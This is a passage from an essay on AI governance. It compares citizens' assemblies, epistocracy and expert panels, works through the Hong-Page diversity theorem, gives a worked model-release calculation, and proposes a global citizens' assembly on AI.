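| Case | What the sponsor promised | What it asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, reactors | To respect the result | Finish or cancel two reactors | The president accepted the citizens' choice |
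| Ireland, abortion | To respond to each recommendation | What to do about a constitutional ban | Voters removed the ban |
| Ireland, fixed-term parliaments | To respond to each recommendation | Whether to have them | No change |
| France, climate | To pass on proposals "without a filter" | How to cut emissions by at least 40% | The government weakened many of the proposals |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Nothing binding | What rules a chatbot should follow | One principle added five months later |
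| OpenAI, 2025 | Nothing binding | Which responses people preferred | Some changes adopted, others deferred or rejected |

A specific question makes it harder for the sponsor to adopt only the convenient parts of an answer. The South Korean government could finish the reactors or cancel them, whereas the French government could weaken each of the 149 proposals it received and still claim to have adopted it. But a narrow question also gives the sponsor more control over what people can say, so a public promise to respond is worth less if the sponsor has left out the option people want.

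A duty to respond makes it harder for a government or company to quietly ignore a proposal, though it doesn't force them to agree. OpenAI did some of this voluntarily by publishing its reasons for rejecting or deferring proposals. Critics can now dispute its reason for refusing tailored political messages, for example. A stronger duty would set a deadline and require the company to explain what evidence would change its decision.

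A sponsor becomes less willing to change a decision once it has spent money or made promises. South Korea paused construction of its reactors while citizens considered them, although this was expensive. A company that consulted people a week before releasing a model would already have customers waiting and computing capacity reserved. It would do better to ask the public months earlier what conditions a release should meet.

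However, these features may partly result from the sponsor's willingness to change, as well as contribute to it. A government that expects to like the answer can safely promise to follow it, and a company can ask a specific question about a rule it already wants to rewrite. South Korea's case is stronger evidence than most because its president had promised to halt the reactors but accepted a vote to finish them.

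Companies could test much more clearly whether public input influences their decisions. Before a consultation, OpenAI could give an independent auditor a sealed record of the decision it would make without public input. Afterwards, it would publish that record with its final decision and explain any difference. If the two decisions matched every time, even when participants objected, people could fairly conclude that the consultations had little effect.

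## Which AI decisions to give to citizens and which to experts

A company or government willing to act on public input still has to choose which questions to put to the public. That choice depends partly on how to make up for voters having little reason to study the issues. The philosopher Jason Brennan would give more voting power to people who know more, Somin would leave fewer matters to politics, and Landemore would give many political decisions to assemblies chosen by lot. A good remedy has to give somebody a reason to learn, keep shared errors from deciding the result, and let someone check the decision-makers. For frontier AI, it must also protect people abroad, since criminals could use a model released in California to attack a hospital in Kenya.

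### More weight for informed voters

Brennan (2016) calls a system that gives more power to knowledgeable voters an "epistocracy". *Finding the Epistocrats* (Kogelmann, 2022) recounts his argument that people have a right to a competent electorate, just as they have a right to a competent jury. Few people would accept a murder verdict from jurors who had ignored the evidence. One version of epistocracy gives extra votes to anyone who passes a test of political knowledge. Another picks 10,000 citizens at random just before an election, prepares them with an exercise and lets only them vote. In a third, the "simulated oracle", everyone states their policy preferences, takes a test and reports details such as age and income. Statisticians then estimate what the same population would want if it were better informed, much as Caplan did for economics.

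An extra vote is a weak reward for studying, because two votes are almost as unlikely as one to decide a national election. A test for the extra vote would therefore mostly select people who already know the answers. The lottery gives people more reason to learn. If the winning margin is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range of ten percentage points, one vote among 10,000 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive. If studying improves accuracy by five points and $1,000 is at stake for each of 340 million people, as assumed earlier, it is worth only 5 cents to a self-interested voter but $17 million to a full altruist. Lopez Guerra (2021) defends the lottery against democrats who want everyone to vote and against epistocrats who doubt it would produce competent voters.

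Someone has to write the test, and Brennan suggests using the US citizenship exam or letting voters choose the test, since it may be easier to say what a good voter should know than to settle trade policy. But the citizenship exam doesn't cover AI, and a test about AI could not include a question on how likely a catastrophe is, because experts disagree about the answer. Similarly, if the simulated oracle used the AI experts in Pew's survey as the informed group, it might estimate that an informed public would be about three times as hopeful about AI, even though some of the difference between experts and the public comes from who chooses a career in AI.

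Kogelmann's main objection is that a test can measure knowledge but not motives. Anyone taking an exam can claim to care about justice. Employees of frontier AI companies would do very well on an AI test, and many of them would gain from looser rules. Kogelmann accepts that a partly competent electorate might still do better than the present one, and thinks that only more evidence can settle this. But even with a perfect test, people in other countries would have no vote, though they would suffer if American voters accepted too much risk.

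### Fewer decisions for voters

Somin's remedy is to let people make more decisions for themselves. A car buyer's choice determines which car they get, so they have a reason to compare models, and they need to know only what suits them. Somin adds that voters could more easily monitor a government that did less. *Introduction, Free to Move* (Somin, 2020) extends the argument to choosing where to live. Moving is expensive, but Somin replied in a piece for the Mercatus Center (2020) that it would cost less if towns and private organisations had more authority, since a family can change towns more easily than states.

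Letting users choose between assistants works well for much of a chatbot's behaviour. Someone who dislikes an assistant's tone, or its refusal to write erotica, can try another one in minutes. A company hardly needs a citizens' assembly to decide whether its chatbot should tell jokes. Public attention is scarce, so it is better saved for decisions that individual users cannot make for themselves.

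Individual choice fails when a model harms people who never used it. A hospital cannot avoid a cyberattack by choosing a different chatbot. One customer switching to a safer developer has almost no effect on whether a riskier one releases its next model, so customers have as little reason as voters to study the riskier developer's safeguards. Moving to another country offers little protection against an attack over the internet, and none against a disaster that kills everyone. Somin conceded in 2010 that only government may be able to provide national defence or control pollution over a wide area, and catastrophic AI risk is the same kind of problem.

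Competition between places could even increase the risk. Suppose a state of 5 million people would gain $1 billion by using weak safety rules to attract a developer whose models would impose an expected loss of $10 billion, spread evenly over 8 billion people. The state's residents would bear only about $6 million of that loss. Somin considers fears of such "races to the bottom" overblown, and they may be for schools or local taxes, where residents live with the results of their own laws, but in this case nearly all the victims live elsewhere.

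### Assemblies chosen by lot

Landemore blames elections for much of what is wrong with politics. *Think You Can Do Better Than Our Politicians?* argues that elections favour people who are rich, well connected and sure of themselves, and leave out "the shy". A lottery brings shy people in. Landemore also wants the people chosen by lottery to have a say in which experts they hear, which would partly answer Somin's worry that organisers will choose the evidence.

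Of the remedies for rational ignorance, a citizens' assembly gives ordinary people the strongest reason to learn, because a member of a small panel has far more influence than a voter. Members don't run for election, so lobbyists have no campaigns to fund. But voters can't remove members either, so someone outside the assembly has to check its work. Landemore says that assemblies often make better recommendations than elected politicians. The French climate convention is weak evidence for this, because its members never found out whether their plan would cut emissions by the required 40%.

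Landemore also draws on the Hong–Page theorem to argue that a varied group can find better answers than a group of the ablest individuals. *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (Landemore, 2012) illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror's doubts start a discussion that brings out facts the others had missed. Since an assembly can seat only so many people, Landemore (2013) concludes that choosing members at random is the best way to make it varied.

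### Whether diversity beats ability

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page first simulated problem solvers searching a circle of 2,000 solutions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three numbers, such as 1, 4 and 11, and checked the solutions that many steps ahead, moving whenever it found a higher value. When one got stuck, the next took over, until none could improve the result. On average, the ten best individual solvers reached 92.6 as a group, while ten random solvers reached 94.5. The best solvers tended to use similar numbers, so they got stuck in the same places.

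Hong and Page added a theorem to explain this. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with three problem solvers and four solutions, here worth 25, 50, 75 and 100.

| Starting point | A reaches | B reaches | C reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A is the best individual, averaging 75 compared with about 69 for B and C. But A gets stuck at 50, and so would a team of copies of A. A and B together always reach 100. The theorem assumes that nobody makes a solution worse, that nobody always finds the best one, that for every other solution there is somebody who can improve it, and that one individual is the best on average. A large enough random group will almost certainly include everyone it needs. It therefore outperforms a group of the best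 performers picked from a much larger pool with many copies of each individual, because that group would contain only copies of A.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem has little to do with choosing people, because employers don't choose among identical copies. Suppose there are six problem solvers, one for each face of a die, and each throw adds a copy of the solver it lands on. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six. Ten thousand throws will produce well over fifty copies of the best one, so the "best fifty" will all be identical. Thompson also showed that the theorem was false as stated, because it needed a further condition, such as that no two solutions have the same value. Once corrected, it shows little more than that a whole team that always succeeds will beat one member who sometimes fails.

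Thompson also reran the simulation and found that the most diverse possible groups did worse than the typical random group, which suggested that randomness caused the result. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, disputed this because they found diverse groups that regularly beat random ones. They also confirmed the original result, with random groups of nine beating the nine best individuals in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

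But Grim and colleagues noticed that the "best" individuals had merely been lucky. Because the values were random, doing well on one problem gave no advantage on the next. When they made neighbouring solutions similar in value, skill carried over between problems and groups of experts usually won. Skill at finding software flaws also carries over from one system to the next, so this result supports having specialists test whether an AI model is dangerous.

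The theorem also cannot support a simple vote on whether to release a model. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) shows that the theorem's assumptions contradict one another when there are only two options. The theorem assumes that somebody can move from the wrong option to the right one, but that person would then always be right, and it also assumes that nobody always is. It also requires everyone to rank the solutions in the same order, but a hospital and a security company may rank release policies very differently.

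For votes and estimates, Landemore relies on another of Hong and Page's results:

(group's error)² = average of (each person's error)² − spread of the estimates

The spread is the average squared distance from the group's mean. If three people put the chance that a safeguard will fail at 10%, 20% and 60%, and the true chance is 40%, their average of 30% is off by ten points, less than any one of their estimates. If all three had said 10%, the average would be off by 30 points. Landemore acknowledges that shared biases can make a majority do worse than one citizen picked at random, but thinks this is unlikely in a free society that encourages dissent. Most AI forecasters, including experts, have made the same mistake of underestimating how fast AI would progress.

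Landemore's case for assemblies on AI is stronger if it doesn't rely on the theorem. Assembly members have a reason to learn about the issue, and a varied group is more likely to include people who know what a cyberattack would do to a small hospital or what a delay would cost a small business.

### A division of labour

If specialists are better at some questions and citizens at others, each group can decide the questions that suit it. The essayist Xiyue (2026) proposes such a division in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. Citizens' assemblies would say what society values and how much risk it will bear. They would also help set the limits of emergency powers in advance, and judge afterwards whether officials and companies had acted properly. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because a diagnosis is urgent, requires expert knowledge and may involve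 information that would be dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would act quickly within the limits already set.

Setting limits in advance solves the timing problem that would have defeated a panel on GPT-6 Astra. It would also have helped before the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, when an assembly could have recommended how long officials may suspend a model without a court's approval and how much of their evidence they must publish. The assembly would not have needed to know how anyone had got around the safeguards.

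The plan's weakness is that whoever makes the diagnosis also decides whether the citizens' limits apply. If officials may suspend a model only after it reaches a "critical" level of danger, the people who define and test for that level hold much of the power. Citizens could reduce that power by requiring a second diagnosis from specialists who answer to someone else.

### A release decision worked through

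Suppose a developer has a model that is good at hacking and must choose between releasing it now and spending three months on better safeguards. The earlier comparison of one person's gain with their expected loss can be extended to everyone affected. G is now what people would gain from having the model three months sooner, p the extra chance of a major attack if the company does not wait, and L the damage it would do. The new term, w, is the weight people put on that damage, which may be more than one if the victims gain nothing from the model. The company should release the model now if

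G > w × p × L

In this example, the gain is $1 billion and the damage is $100 billion. Specialists' estimates of p range from 0.2% to 2%, with a median of 0.5%. The table shows the weighted expected damage and the resulting decision.

| Estimate of the extra risk | Damage counts the same as gains (w = 1) | Damage counts four times as much (w = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, 0.2% | $200 million: release | $800 million: release |
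| Median, 0.5% | $500 million: release | $2 billion: wait |
| Highest, 2% | $2 billion: wait | $8 billion: wait |

The chance of an attack is a factual question, and so is most of what goes into G and L, such as how many hospitals run old software. The weight w is a value judgement. So is the choice of which estimate to act on when specialists disagree, since it depends on whether needless delay or needless danger seems worse. An assembly could settle both value judgements months in advance. If it decided that harm to people who gain nothing should count four times as much, and that companies should act on the median estimate, the company would have to wait.

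Specialists can also change the decision by finding a better option. Suppose giving the model only to vetted organisations would keep half the benefit and remove nine tenths of the risk. Under the assembly's rules, this option would be worth $300 million more than waiting, while full release would be worth $1 billion less. Citizens are unlikely to think of such an option if nobody tells them it is technically possible.

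### Whether facts and values can be separated

Critics of this division can point out that value judgements enter the technical work long before deliberation begins. Suppose testers let a model attempt 100 break-ins and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, because a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. To bring the limit down to 1%, the testers would need about 300 failures in a row. Deciding when to stop means weighing the time and money more tests would take against the danger of false reassurance. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, and a specialist who reports only that the model is "safe" has made that trade-off for everyone else.

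Testers also decide what to look for. A company that tests for hacking and biological weapons, but not for harm to children, has judged which dangers matter. Citizens, in turn, need some technical knowledge to set workable limits. A panel might demand that the chance of a major attack stay below one in a million without realising that no test could show this, or that the rule would have blocked every recent model.

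Citizens and specialists can still divide the work, although the objection is right that nobody can cleanly separate technical questions from value judgments. Specialists can report how many attempts they made and what range of risk the results leave open, and citizens can decide how much certainty to require. Before a panel settles on a limit, specialists can show which past releases it would have stopped, and members can revise the limit. This takes more than one meeting, so it suits general rules better than a single urgent decision.

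The objection also weakens the case for leaving everything to specialists. If technical findings always contain some value judgements, the people who make those findings are deciding how much danger others will face.

### Experts have incentives too

Public choice theory applies to specialists as much as to voters. An employee with $2 million of shares in an AI company might expect a three-month delay to a model's release to cut the shares' value by 5%, or $100,000. If the employee cares only about themselves and values their life at $10 million, they will favour release without the delay unless it raises their chance of dying by more than 1 in 100. Most employees presumably care about other people too, and some may resign rather than release a model they think dangerous. But nobody should rely on a shareholder's judgement alone when deciding whether to release a model.

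Regulators have different incentives. An official who approves a model that causes a disaster may lose their job, but if the official delays a harmless model, hardly anyone will notice the lost benefits. This would make regulators too cautious. An official who hopes to work for an AI company later may instead be too lenient. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger among AI regulators, and the answer may vary by agency.

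Voters are badly placed to correct either mistake. Somin notes that even poorly informed voters can punish large and obvious failures, such as losing a war, but a safety threshold that is slightly too low is not obvious to anyone outside the field. Companies also lobby regulators, and few citizens follow what the companies ask for.

A public body, rather than the developer, could choose outside testers and pay them the same whatever they find. Specialists could also record their forecasts before a release for reviewers to score later. Scoring works poorly for rare disasters, because someone who puts the risk at 0.5% and someone who puts it at 0.01% will both usually see no disaster. It works better for predictions that soon come true or fail, such as how many weeks outsiders will need to get around a safeguard.

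A citizens' review panel could also monitor the specialists for the public. Its members would have time and a reason to learn, which most voters lack. South Australia's jurors found a weak point in an expert forecast in six days. But a panel that relies on the company for evidence will struggle to find what the company missed or left out, so it would need its own investigators and the power to demand documents.

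As a different kind of check, Brennan proposes a council of citizens who have passed a competency test and can veto laws but not make them. A similar council could block the release of a model. However, if its members expected blame for approving a model that caused a disaster but not for causing a delay, they would have the same reason as regulators to be too cautious.

### A global assembly

All of these arrangements leave out most of the people at risk. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a perfect American assembly would accept risks on behalf of the other 96%. This is the main argument for a global citizens' assembly, which would draw its members by lot from the whole world.

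A first global citizens' assembly took place around the COP26 climate summit in 2021, and Connected by Data's *A permanent Global Citizens’ Assembly* (2024) announced an Oxford workshop on how such a body could deal with AI. Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, used interviews and workshops held that year to develop several designs. According to The Living Library, one of them would have citizens review AI summits and scientific reports. Landemore has a more ambitious plan, in which national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global one. The global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, would approve or rewrite a constitution for AI.

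A global assembly would probably cancel out some errors that a national one would not. Pessimism about AI is less common outside the United States, so members of a mixed group would be less likely to start out leaning the same way. But they would all depend on the same briefing, translated into dozens of languages, and whoever wrote it would have great influence. If AI companies ran the earlier online consultation, as Landemore proposes, their models would summarise public opinion about those companies, a conflict of interest that Landemore acknowledges.

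Members of a global citizens' assembly would have more reason to study the issues if they expected anyone to act on their decisions. Of 100 members drawn in proportion to population, about four would come from the United States and about 35 from India and China. The US government, which has legal power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would have little reason to follow their decisions. Landemore accepts that the assembly's constitution would not be legally binding and compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or AI chips. This threat would be weakest against the United States, since American companies design most of the leading chips.

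Reviewing scientific reports and summits is a smaller task with a better chance of success. The assembly would have a published text to examine and a deadline, and governments already attending a summit could promise to respond. Members could say how much risk they would accept for the benefits they expect, and specialists could publish the range of risks they think current models pose. Governments could still ignore the assembly, but they could no longer assume that people outside the countries building frontier AI accept the risk.
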